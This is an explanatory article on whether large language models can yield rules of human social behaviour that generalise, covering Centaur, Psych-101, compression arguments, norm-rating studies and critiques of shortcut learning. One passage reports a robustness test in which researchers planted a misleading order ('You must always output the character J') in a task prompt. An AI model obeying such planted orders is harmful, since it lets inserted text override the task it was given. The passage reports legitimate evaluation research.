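# Inducing rules of social behaviour from large language models, and whether their predictions generalise

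## What it means to induce a rule from a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from large collections of text. Much of that text records what people say, want and do. Since the early 2020s, social scientists have used LLMs to predict how people will answer a survey or play a game for money, often using a model in place of human subjects. Some researchers also want the rules by which people behave, in a form that somebody can read and apply to new cases. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can supply such rules, partly because they use the same words for different things.

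A *regularity* is any pattern in behaviour that lets one predict some cases from others, even if nobody can put it into words. A *rule* is a regularity stated explicitly, in words, a formula or a program, so that somebody can apply it to a new case. *Rule induction* is the step from particular cases to a rule. He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, use "induction" more narrowly. They follow the philosopher Charles Peirce, who called forming a hypothesis abduction, deriving its consequences deduction, and checking those consequences against new observations induction. In most experiments with LLMs, the word has the wider sense.

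### Why a text predictor contains traces of social behaviour

Developers make an LLM in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections whenever its prediction is off. This produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers use example answers, human ratings and problems whose answers a program can check to turn the base model into something that follows instructions, reasons step by step or holds a conversation.

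A network will make fewer errors in predicting the next line of a quarrel, or of a haggle over a used car, if it has learned something about how people quarrel and haggle, even though nobody puts a theory of human behaviour into the process. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, describes the social patterns in training text as partly apparent and partly latent, and notes that philosophers still argue over how accurately language represents life as people live it. The text also includes a good deal of published psychology and economics, which complicates testing.

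Training a language model on descriptions of people can change how it behaves towards them. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment with matched sets of synthetic documents about people who use AI assistants. The sets described similar tasks and settings, but most users had prosocial intentions in one set and antisocial intentions in another. Copies of the same LLM, each trained further on one set, then differed in how they trusted and cooperated.

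### Three separate questions

When an LLM accurately predicts what people do in an experiment, there are three further questions: whether it has learned a regularity, whether anyone can state that regularity as a rule, and whether predictions made with the rule hold outside that experiment. People often treat these as one question, but answering yes to one doesn't settle the other two.

A model can learn a regularity that its training text hardly ever states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models, each on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from one belief about oneself (that one is incapable, say, or unlovable). Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the reactions. When asked about things the training had not covered, including how one copes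 and how one explains events, the models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. The researchers knew the belief because they had written the reactions from it, but nobody has such an answer to check against when a model learns from ordinary text.

Stating the regularity is a further step, and models often fail at it. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, had GPT-4 sort coloured shapes by a hidden rule and write down the rule it was using. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", it labelled 93 per cent of the later objects correctly, about as well as people do. Its final written rule was equivalent to the true one in 44 per cent of cases. People may be no better at stating their rules. In the earlier study that supplied the task, participants described their rules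 much less specifically than they seemed to apply them.

In *Structured but Silent* (2026), a simple classifier reading a model's internal states correctly identified which capabilities a query required, on all three dimensions, 94 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the model directly, it got all three right 68 per cent of the time.

A model that succeeds at a task without stating the rule behind it may not have learned that rule, either. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses small text adventures to score how well models act on a hidden rule separately from how well they describe it. Some models acted on the rule fairly well but scored near zero on describing it, and on some tasks the most likely explanation for their success was that they copied items from the examples.

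Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and argues that the best of what LLMs can do will never fit into readable rules. Cheng reasons that a complete set of such rules would amount to an expert system, the older kind of AI program that runs on hand-written rules, and that expert systems have always been weaker than LLMs, so no complete set exists. The second premise is weak. The rule sets people have managed to write were weaker than LLMs, but it doesn't follow that every possible readable rule set would be. Also, somebody who wants to predict how people share money needs rules only for the part of the model that bears on sharing.

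### How far a new situation lies from the data

The third question has no single answer, because "elsewhere" can mean a similar setting or a very different one. A *setting* is the combination of task, incentives, options and population under which people act. The *training distribution* is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which a model's training data came. *Out-of-distribution generalisation* is accurate prediction on cases that differ in kind from those in the training distribution.

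In the dictator game, a standard experiment in economics, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second person, who has no say.

| What is new | Starting from a 20-dollar dictator game |
|---|---|
| The people | Another group divides 20 dollars |
| The numbers | A group divides 5 dollars |
| The rules or incentives | The second person may refuse, and then neither gets anything |
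| The kind of task | Three people decide how much to pay into a common pool |
| A situation nobody has listed | Whatever people next have to share, on terms no researcher has written down |

Experimenters follow roughly this order. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained an LLM further on the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. This made it a *behavioural foundation model*, one meant to predict people across many tasks. They tested it on new participants in the same experiments, then on a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, then on a gambling task with three options where the closest training tasks had two, and finally on logical reasoning, which they had excluded from the training data.

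How well predictions generalise depends on how much the new setting differs from the original one. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs short profiles of how people had behaved in earlier games. The profiles carried over better to new designs of the same game than to a different type of game, where some profiles made predictions worse than using no profile. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found that models fitted to survey answers did well on unseen questions in the same domain, but that transfer to another topic depended on how the two topics were related.

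The bottom row of the table differs from the rest in whether a researcher can list the settings of interest. With a list, made for example by varying the number of players and the stakes in every combination, a researcher can draw some settings at random, collect human answers and estimate a model's accuracy over the whole list. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why this estimate is sound. Without a list, the researcher cannot draw the random sample that the estimate requires.

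### What an ordinary test leaves out

The usual check in machine learning is to test a model on *held-out data*, which are reserved for testing and not used in training. To interpret the result, one needs to know whether the researchers held out people, sessions, settings or whole tasks. In the first of the Centaur tests, Binz and colleagues trained on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10 per cent. The test participants were new, but they read the same instructions and chose among the same options for the same rewards. A random split of one dataset tests only the top row of the table, because whatever is constant across the dataset is constant in both parts, and relying on it does not lower a model's score.

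Even that is undermined by *leakage*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, which makes recall look like prediction. An LLM that has read a famous experiment and many textbook summaries of it may "predict" the result perfectly but be useless for predicting the next experiment. Hullman and colleagues report that checks for leakage are rare. They cite a review of 53 comparisons between LLMs and human subjects, in which only one compared the models' predictions for novel scenarios with people's predictions of the same data. Researchers can address leakage by using models whose training text is open to inspection, or human data published after the model's training cutoff. Na and colleagues did the latter.

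### Two instructions for dividing 20 dollars

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, use an invented example to introduce their method of choosing instructions for LLMs. Eight people, each with 20 dollars to divide, offer 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. An LLM with no special instruction offers 3 or 4. A researcher then tries two instructions, "choose a number between 6 and 9" and "be self-interested but fair". Suppose the second also produces offers from 6 to 9, so that both instructions fit the people's offers.

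Splitting the data does not separate them, because all eight offers lie between 6 and 9, whichever four are used for training and whichever four for testing. Even eight thousand offers would not help if they all came from people dividing 20 dollars.

The two instructions give different predictions in a 5-dollar game, where people offer 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 dollars. The first calls for offers of 6 to 9 dollars, which nobody can make. The second still leads to offers somewhat below half. In Manning and Horton's terms, the first instruction had overfitted to the whole process that produced the data, and no sample from that process could have revealed this.

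Testing on one more game rules out one bad rule, though, and others may still pass. A third instruction, "offer between 30 and 45 per cent", fits the 20-dollar offers exactly, and for 5 dollars it gives $1.50 to $2.25, which is near enough to pass. In the public-goods game that Manning and Horton use as their target, three people have 5 dollars each and may pay any part of it into a pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among them. Each dollar paid in returns one dollar to the payer and gives each of the others a dollar too. A self-interested but fair person therefore loses nothing by paying in everything, while someone following the percentage rule, if it applies at all, would pay in about 2 dollars. Only human data from that game could show which prediction is closer to what people do. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem of which patterns in past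 cases one may project onto new ones.

The second instruction generalises as well as it does partly because it leaves so much unspecified. The LLM has to fill in what "fair" means in each game, using what it learned from its training text. He and Chen illustrate this with the sentence "Sam is a dragon", from which an English reader may conclude that Sam is dangerous and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune. In a program, the same sentence would imply only what the programmer had defined. A rule in words therefore depends on the background knowledge of whoever applies it, and that knowledge partly explains why the rule predicts well when it does.

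### How to score a prediction

Two kinds of score recur in this research. One is based on the probability a model gave to what people did. Researchers usually average the logarithms of these probabilities over all responses and change the sign, which gives the *negative log-likelihood*, where lower is better. In the 20-dollar game, "choose a number between 6 and 9" gives each human offer a probability of one quarter, for a score of 1.39. Spreading the probability evenly over all whole-dollar offers from 0 to 20 scores 3.04. In the 5-dollar game, the same rule gives the human offers zero probability, so its score is infinite.

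The score measures how well a model predicts people's answers, including their mistakes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a session in which a participant is asked whether "seaplane" is an English word and presses the key for no. A model does well on that item if it predicted "no", even though that answer is wrong.

Small differences in this score can matter. For new participants in familiar experiments, Binz and colleagues report 0.44 for Centaur and 0.58 for the LLM they built it from. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, and the original LLM about 56 per cent. Both models were given the person's earlier choices, which makes the task easier than simulating a whole session from scratch.

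The other kind of score compares two distributions of answers. The *Wasserstein distance* is how far, on average, the answers in one set would have to shift to turn it into the other. The uninstructed LLM's offers of $3 or $4 are $4.13 away from the eight human offers. Comparing averages gives the same figure here, but it can miss differences between distributions. If half the simulated people offered $5 and half offered $10, their average would match the human average of $7.50, but the distance would still be $1.50. Manning and Horton use another measure, the *KL divergence*, which is zero for a perfect match. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between how often people gave an answer and the probability the model assigned it.

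A raw distance is hard to judge, so Na and colleagues put theirs on a scale where 0 is the result of an uninformed guess and 100 is about as close as a second sample of people would come. They also point out that if one pools the answers from several designs of a game, a simulation can get the overall mix right while assigning the answers to the wrong designs.

### Four answers

There are four views on whether LLMs can yield rules that hold in new situations. The first is that a large enough model with enough records of behaviour will come to contain whatever governs that behaviour. The second, which is close to Madden's, is that models fit patterns without learning rules, and do well only on cases like those they have seen. The third is that theory has to supply the rules, as the idea of fairness did in the dictator game, and the LLM then applies them. The fourth is that social life has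 no fixed rules to recover, because people change what they do, sometimes in response to the rule that described them.

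## The view that enough data recovers the rules of behaviour

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that predicting the next piece of text very well requires understanding whatever produced it. For text written by people, a predictor would have to answer the question "What is it about people that creates their behaviors?" In his view, a good enough predictor would infer people's thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things from the text. Sutskever also expected it to extrapolate, within limits, by making decent guesses about what someone would do if they had a combination of characteristics that no real person has.

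*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) explains how text could carry this information. In its simplified picture, each writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes accordingly. The opening of a text therefore narrows down what its writer believes and wants. After a complaint about a late parcel, for example, a demand for a refund is more likely than thanks. A model can use such clues without having beliefs or desires of its own. Some text, such as program output, doesn't fit this picture.

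There is some evidence for this view from inside a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reasons much as Sutskever did that predicting human text well takes "some grasp of emotional dynamics". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. So at least one LLM represents some of what moves people, although having a concept of anger is not the same as having a rule for what angry people do.

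### Prediction as compression

The mathematical version of the argument starts from the fact that predictable data can be stored in fewer bits. If a model assigns probability *p* to an outcome, an efficient code for it takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so likely outcomes get short codes. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) credits a 2023 talk by Sutskever with popularising this way of looking at LLMs.

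For example, a code that treats every whole-dollar offer from 0 to 20 as equally likely needs 4.39 bits for each of the eight offers in the 20-dollar dictator game, or 35 bits in all. A code that allows only offers from 6 to 9 needs 2 bits each, or 16 in all. The message must also specify the range, which takes another 8 bits because there are 231 possible ranges. The second code therefore needs 24 bits in total, still fewer than the first.

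Under the principle of *minimum description length*, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total when the length of its own description is added to the length of the data's description with the model's help. Memorising the eight offers would save nothing, because the model's description would then contain the whole list. With eight thousand offers in the same proportions, describing the range still takes 8 bits but saves more than 19,000. The more cases there are, the more bits are saved by finding what they have in common. A compact description of many cases works like a rule in that it yields a prediction for a new case, even if nobody can read the description.

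Proponents can answer the objection that a network with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is too large to be a compact description by arguing that parameter count is the wrong measure. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of questions, the same untrained network and the same training procedure, and the sender has to transmit the answers. The sender transmits the first batch, both sides train on it, and the sender encodes the second batch using the network's new predictions. They repeat this for each remaining batch. The receiver ends up with the trained network without ever being sent its parameters. Sending the answers this way takes more bits than it would if both sides had started with the trained network, and the difference measures how much the network had to learn from the data.

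Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, this excess sets an upper limit, on average, on the description length of what the network learned. A short description limits the error on new data. In their tests on two standard datasets of labelled images, the excess tracked the generalisation error with correlations above 0.9. At least for images, then, what a huge network learns can have a short description.

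### The premise that needs evidence

All of this concerns new cases of the same kind as the old ones. Inferring rules of behaviour from it also requires assuming that the shortest description that training finds holds for other kinds of cases.

The usual guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training data, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose the shortest rule that fits *n* randomly drawn cases perfectly takes *k* bits to describe. Then, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, its error rate on new cases from that distribution is no more than about (0.69*k* + 3)/*n*. For a 100-bit rule and 10,000 cases, that is 0.7 per cent. At most 2¹⁰⁰ rules have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer, so a bad one is unlikely to fit all 10,000 cases by luck. Two rules that fit the training data equally well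 and have similar guarantees can still disagree on every case outside that distribution.

The same researchers compared two ways of learning problems that break into smaller problems, as nested arithmetic does. One model read all the working so far at each step, and the other read only the current subproblem. On new problems like the training ones, the first model needed more examples to reach the same accuracy as the second. On problems with only modestly longer working, the first model's accuracy collapsed while the second stayed accurate. A model that reads all the working can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier number that happened to equal the answer throughout training. A preference for short descriptions selects this shortcut because it is shorter than the true rule.

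"Choose a number between 6 and 9" is a shortcut of this kind. It takes 8 bits and fits every offer.

A proponent's best reply is that the data need to be varied as well as plentiful. If they include games with 5, 10 and 50 dollars, a description by dollar ranges needs a new range for each game, whereas "be self-interested but fair" covers them all, provided the reader already knows what fairness means. With enough variety, the general rule becomes the shorter description. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how much variety is enough. "Offer between 30 and 45 per cent" is also short and covers all those games, but it gives no sensible prediction for a common pool.

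Ordinary training does not directly search for the shortest description either. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that training objectives with nearly that aim exist for the type of network behind LLMs, and describes the hoped-for benefit as "potentially greater generalization".

By November 2025, Sutskever sounded less sure of how far models extrapolate. In a second interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared them to a student who masters competitive programming through 10,000 hours of practice but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours. Sutskever also recalled a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks. Sutskever said it was not obvious that pre-training gives a model an equivalent of emotion.

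### Centaur

Centaur is the main attempt to supply enough variety. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its dataset, Psych-101, which holds 10,681,650 choices from the 160 experiments. The researchers looked for experiments that had public records of every choice and could be put into words without losing much information. They transcribed each experiment by hand, so that one text contains one person's whole session. A typical text explains that there are two slot machines, then lists which one the person chose each time and what it paid. In other experiments people pick between lotteries, remember letters or predict the weather from tarot cards.

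The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM from Meta with 70 billion parameters, using a method called QLoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed, stores them at low precision to save memory, and adds a small trainable correction to each layer of the network. A layer that turns 8,000 inputs into 8,000 outputs has 64 million parameters. The correction reduces the 8,000 inputs to 8 numbers, then expands these to 8,000 outputs, which takes only 128,000 parameters. In total, the corrections amounted to 0.15 per cent of Llama's size. Training made one pass through the data and took about five days on a single graphics processor. It counted only errors in predicting human choices, not errors in predicting the instructions.

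Such a small addition was enough, which suggests that Llama had already learned much of what was needed from ordinary text. The content of the additional training also matters, because versions of Llama that other developers had trained further to follow instructions, play roles or reason predicted people's choices no better than Llama itself.

The researchers compared Centaur with 14 established models from psychology and statistics. These included prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risky gains and losses, and several models of learning from reward. On new participants in familiar experiments, Centaur's negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the established models (lower is better). Centaur did better in all but one experiment.

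This comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each established model had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur takes a person's earlier choices as input and can adjust to that person during the session. The learning models also use past payoffs, but they assume that everybody learns from them in the same way. In two experiments the researchers could estimate the upper limit on how well people's choices can be predicted. Centaur exceeded that estimate, which they attribute to its use of context.

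Centaur also played whole sessions by itself, with its own choices as the only history. In a gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, with nearly the same spread. In another test, closer to social behaviour, Centaur had to predict how another player would act in four economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time when the other player was a person and 35 per cent when it was an artificial agent with matching statistics. Human participants had shown the same difference.

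Tests on experiments outside Psych-101 are the most relevant to whether Centaur's predictions hold elsewhere. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, which are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| What was new | Closest material in the training data | Centaur | Llama | Established model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story: magic carpets | The same task with spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
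| The structure: three options | Similar tasks with two options, or with more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain: logical reasoning | Reasoning about probabilities and causes | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur predicted better in every comparison. Its margin over the established model is largest in the second row, where that model did hardly better than guessing, which would score 1.10. The researchers had fitted the established model's parameters to a two-option task and applied them unchanged to this three-option one. Its poor score shows that those parameters did not transfer, but refitting the model to three options might give a very different score. For logical reasoning, the researchers saw no sensible way to build a competing model. On that task, Centaur typically gave the answer people chose a probability of 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Llama, which is an improvement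 but not a close prediction.

Centaur also did well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Its uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to choose, though it was trained only on choices. The researchers also looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments in Psych-101 and found none.

Of the settings in the table, only logical reasoning is clearly a new domain. The magic carpets change the names of things but not the task. The training data included tasks with two and four options, so a task with three falls between them. A model that had learned general rules of choice would pass these two tests, but so might one that interpolates between similar experiments.

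*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) takes the results as proof that Centaur can "transfer behavioral regularities across tasks". Binz and colleagues claim a little less. They say the next step is to translate Centaur into a unified theory of cognition, which implies that it isn't one yet. Their data are mostly about learning and decision-making, and they list social psychology and economic games among the areas still to add, so the dataset contains rather little of the behaviour that social rules would describe. Critics have also questioned whether Centaur properly uses the task descriptions it is given.

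### Judging what is appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for rules that are unmistakably social, in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 places or occasions, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked LLMs, with no further training, to estimate each scenario's average rating five times, and averaged the answers.

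GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings and missed them by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. Participants could only give whole numbers, so a fairer comparison rounds the models' answers too. With rounding, GPT-4.5 was closer to the average ratings than 99.6 per cent of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7 per cent, GPT-5 than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0 per cent.

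These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the models estimated the group's average while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose five people rate eating on a bus at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5, and the five differ from it by 1.6 points on average, although none of them has made a mistake. A model that answers 5.7 is closer to the average than four of the five. The person who said 5 is closer than the model here but will differ from the average on other scenarios, so over 50 scenarios a decent estimate of the average will be closer than almost anybody's own ratings.

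Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge what is appropriate are reporting a shared standard, so each rating estimates the same thing. Even so, a single person's rating contains individual error that averaging would remove. The study's figures imply that ratings of one scenario typically scatter by about 2 points, so the average of six or seven people picked at random would be about as accurate as GPT-4.5.

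Accuracy of this kind also does not require a rule. A printed list of the 555 averages would score perfectly but could not be used to predict ratings of a 38th behaviour. The models presumably had no such list for the 2023 survey, although its design extends one from 1974 and they may have read ratings from earlier work. Their training text probably contains little discussion of unusual combinations such as jigsaw puzzles in lifts, so it is more plausible that they learned a regularity about what Americans find fitting and applied it to such cases. The study did not extract this regularity from the models or test their predictions outside the United States.

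People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. People may have had hymns and scripture in mind, while the model's estimate may reflect reading a novel. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also estimated too low, though GPT-5 estimated too high. All four models overrated kissing at the cinema, perhaps because films and novels make it look more acceptable than other people in the audience find it. All four underrated mumbling there, even though it is the considerate way to talk during a film.

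Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. A small part of this correlation must come from chance errors in the human averages, which affect every model's score alike. The rest suggests that the models learned similar things from similar text, including the ways text misrepresents life. If so, agreement between several LLMs is weak evidence that they are right about people, and more text of the same kind would not necessarily correct their shared errors.

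### What the newest models are for

Since Centaur, several groups have built behavioural foundation models from other sources of data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Oh and Gobet list Be.FM, which draws on the behavioural science literature, Socrates, which draws on large social surveys, and HumanLLM, which draws on social media. They treat a model in Centaur's style as an estimate of how predictable people are in a certain kind of experiment, and therefore of how much a theory still has to explain. They don't consider it a theory of cognition, because it doesn't explain how a choice comes about. *BehaviorBench* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows systematically how well behavioural foundation models perform across tasks, contexts and populations, and offers a set of 12 tests for them.

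The aims have nevertheless grown. In November 2026 Ye, Huo and colleagues, in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, presented Chiron, a single model meant to measure a person's psychological traits from what they have written or answered, predict their other answers and choices, and simulate how whole groups respond in experiments. They built it on an LLM from the Qwen family. They trained and tested it on 288,307 records of people and about 1.4 million individual decisions, from 36 areas of behaviour and 78 social science experiments.

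Chiron measures traits by reading a person's records and converting the network's internal state at the end of them into scores on 109 scales, such as conscientiousness, anxiety or need for cognition. It uses the same internal state to predict the person's answers. The researchers trained both abilities together so that the scales would shape what the network retains about a person, which they say should "compress noisy personal records into stable dispositional dimensions". This applies the compression argument to dimensions that psychologists chose in advance.

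Much of Chiron's training data is synthetic. For many traits there was too little real writing with test scores attached, so an LLM wrote 25,000 first-person stories and another LLM judged which of two stories showed more of a trait. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so the researchers generated answers with LLMs and changed as few as possible to make the averages, spread and effects match the published ones. This produced 23,191 virtual respondents for 63 experiments. Many different sets of individual answers would match the same published results, so the set Chiron learned from depends partly on the LLMs that generated the original answers.

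Ye and colleagues call the result a "unified computational instrument" for measuring and predicting behaviour. They report that it predicts behaviour better than general-purpose LLMs do, including in experiments they kept out of training. They want researchers to use it to try out experimental designs, but insist on checking any conclusion with real people. They built in the 109 scales rather than relying on data alone, partly because models trained only to predict behaviour can learn shortcuts that work in one task and fail in others.

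## The view that models fit patterns without learning rules

Critics of behavioural foundation models mostly accept that the models predict well, but dispute how they do it. A flexible model will use anything in its data that correlates with a behaviour, including things that do not influence what people do. Predictions based on such a correlation fail when the situation changes and the correlation no longer holds.

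Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea*, give an example from medicine. Researchers had used an LLM to turn descriptions of diseases into lists of numbers, then fitted a regression to predict people's severity ratings from those numbers. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.725. But guidelines may require health-service staff to describe severe illnesses in gentler language to avoid worrying patients. A regression could then predict severity from gentle wording, and it would rate a gently worded description of a cold as severe.

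The usual test, a random split of the data, can miss a model's failure to learn a rule because it mostly tests cases that lie between those in the training data. Suppose people score 90 per cent on a test after normal sleep, 70 per cent after losing some sleep and 50 per cent after losing a lot. One model predicts from the most similar training cases, and another has learned that less sleep means worse scores. If the researcher holds out the middle group, both models get it right, because its score lies between the other two. If the researcher holds out the group that lost the most sleep, the similarity model predicts about 70 and the other about 50.

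Schlegelmilch and Dome reanalysed several published datasets and found that some predictions outside the trained range were far off and some reversed the true relationship. But their reanalysis concerned this kind of regression, so a fine-tuned model such as Centaur needs its own tests.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

Critics suspect that Centaur relies on a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task information from the record of choices. When they removed the task information, Centaur still predicted better than the established psychological models. In other tasks, where they removed the choices, it predicted worse than those models. They conclude that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that is insensitive to the task.

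A model can reasonably use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. Somebody who has given away half of 20 dollars five times in a row will probably do so again. But a model could rely too heavily on those choices and predict another even split even after the experimenter had changed the game.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order that began "You must always output the character J". If Centaur followed this order, it would predict J every time and match people's choices badly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* gives the order as "Please choose option A", which would test the same thing.

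Centaur did not follow the misleading instructions. Whether it was given those instructions or none, it beat the established models on all four tasks and the original Llama on two. When it was given only the choices, it still beat the established models on two tasks. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They compare it to models that do well on reading tests by favouring the answer "All above choices are correct", because that answer is often right.

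That conclusion is too strong. Centaur predicted best with the original text on every task, so it was using some of the removed information. Even without the instructions, a transcript can make the task fairly clear after a few rounds. In one task, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens, and each round of the transcript describes a tree, the key the person pressed and the points that followed.

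Liu and Ding added the misleading order to deal with this problem, but the text below the order still showed a participant pressing other keys round after round. Anybody asked to guess that participant's next key would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. A good predictor should therefore ignore it too, except in the first round or two, when it has no other evidence. Those rounds have little effect on a score for whole sessions.

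Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the result does not refute the broader programme but does "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science's questions about the findings by the time it published.

### A finer test on smaller models

Oh and Gobet ran a more careful version of this test. They trained eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, in much the same way as Centaur was trained, then removed parts of the text in steps across 27 experiments. After each removal, they measured the share of a model's advantage over guessing that remained.

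| What the models could still read | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The choices and the layout of each round, with vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| A list of the possible answers, and the choices | −0.26 |

Guessing between two options gives a negative log-likelihood of 0.69. If a model scores 0.45 with the full text, retaining 0.84 of its advantage over guessing gives a score of 0.49, which is slightly worse. A value of −0.12 gives 0.72, which is worse than guessing.

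Most of these models' success therefore comes from information about what people saw and what happened to them. As Xie and Zhu had found, choices alone were enough on the two repetitive tasks they had examined. But choices alone were not enough on average across the 27 experiments, so this shortcut cannot be the general explanation.

A negative value means the model did worse than guessing, which requires it to be confident and wrong. Some of these confident errors may come from the unfamiliar text, since no transcript in training had vague words in every round. Training a new model on choices alone would better show how much the choices can predict.

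For two experiments, Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier rounds. In one, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects. The order of the rounds carried no information, and shuffling them hardly changed the predictions. In the other, people chose between amounts of money now and later. Shuffling changed the predictions here, as it should, because each offer depended on the previous answer. If the model had simply looked for streaks, shuffling would have changed its predictions in both experiments.

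For social rules, the critics' most important finding is that deleting the instructions reduced Centaur's performance only slightly. In a task with a hundred similar rounds, the rounds reveal most of what the instructions contain, so training on such sessions gives a model little practice in using instructions. A dictator game that people play once has no earlier rounds, so if the experimenter lets the second person refuse the offer, one sentence in the instructions may be the only sign of the change. None of these experiments tested whether Centaur would take proper account of that sentence.

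Failing on a nonsense prompt is also different from failing on a real new task. A real experiment would not tell participants to press J every time and then record them doing something else. On new tasks that people had done, such as the magic carpet task, Centaur predicted their choices better than the original Llama. Live Science notes that Liu and Ding did not address those results, which a pure shortcut learned from the training transcripts would be unlikely to produce.

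Training on behaviour can help models predict unfamiliar experiments, but much less reliably than familiar ones. On new participants in familiar experiments, all fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best model without such training, but only three did on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. The cognitive scientist Federico Adolfi, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), called 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition".

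### Predicting the next choice and generating a whole session

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice when given that person's real earlier choices. A model that does this well may still behave nothing like a person when it generates a whole session by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, using a task in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until the odds swap without warning.

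Suppose somebody plays machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change and plays machine 2 for the other 45. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But when the model plays by itself, it picks one machine and never switches. It fails to reproduce the person's response to the change, which is the behaviour of interest, and this failure barely lowers its prediction score.

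Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on three tasks, both at predicting people's choices and at making its own. In the slot-machine task, one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after round 50. Centaur predicted choices better than a version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions, but when each model played by itself, Centaur adapted less to the swap. In some runs it kept playing the same machine to the end, and in others it switched back and forth as if at random.

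A formula generated the choices to be predicted in this task, so the comparison is with a textbook learner rather than with people. The formula keeps an estimate of what each machine pays and moves it halfway towards each new payoff, so an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a win and falls to 0.25 after a loss. Still, people reverse their choices some rounds after such a swap, and a simulated participant that never does is of little use for studying how people adapt.

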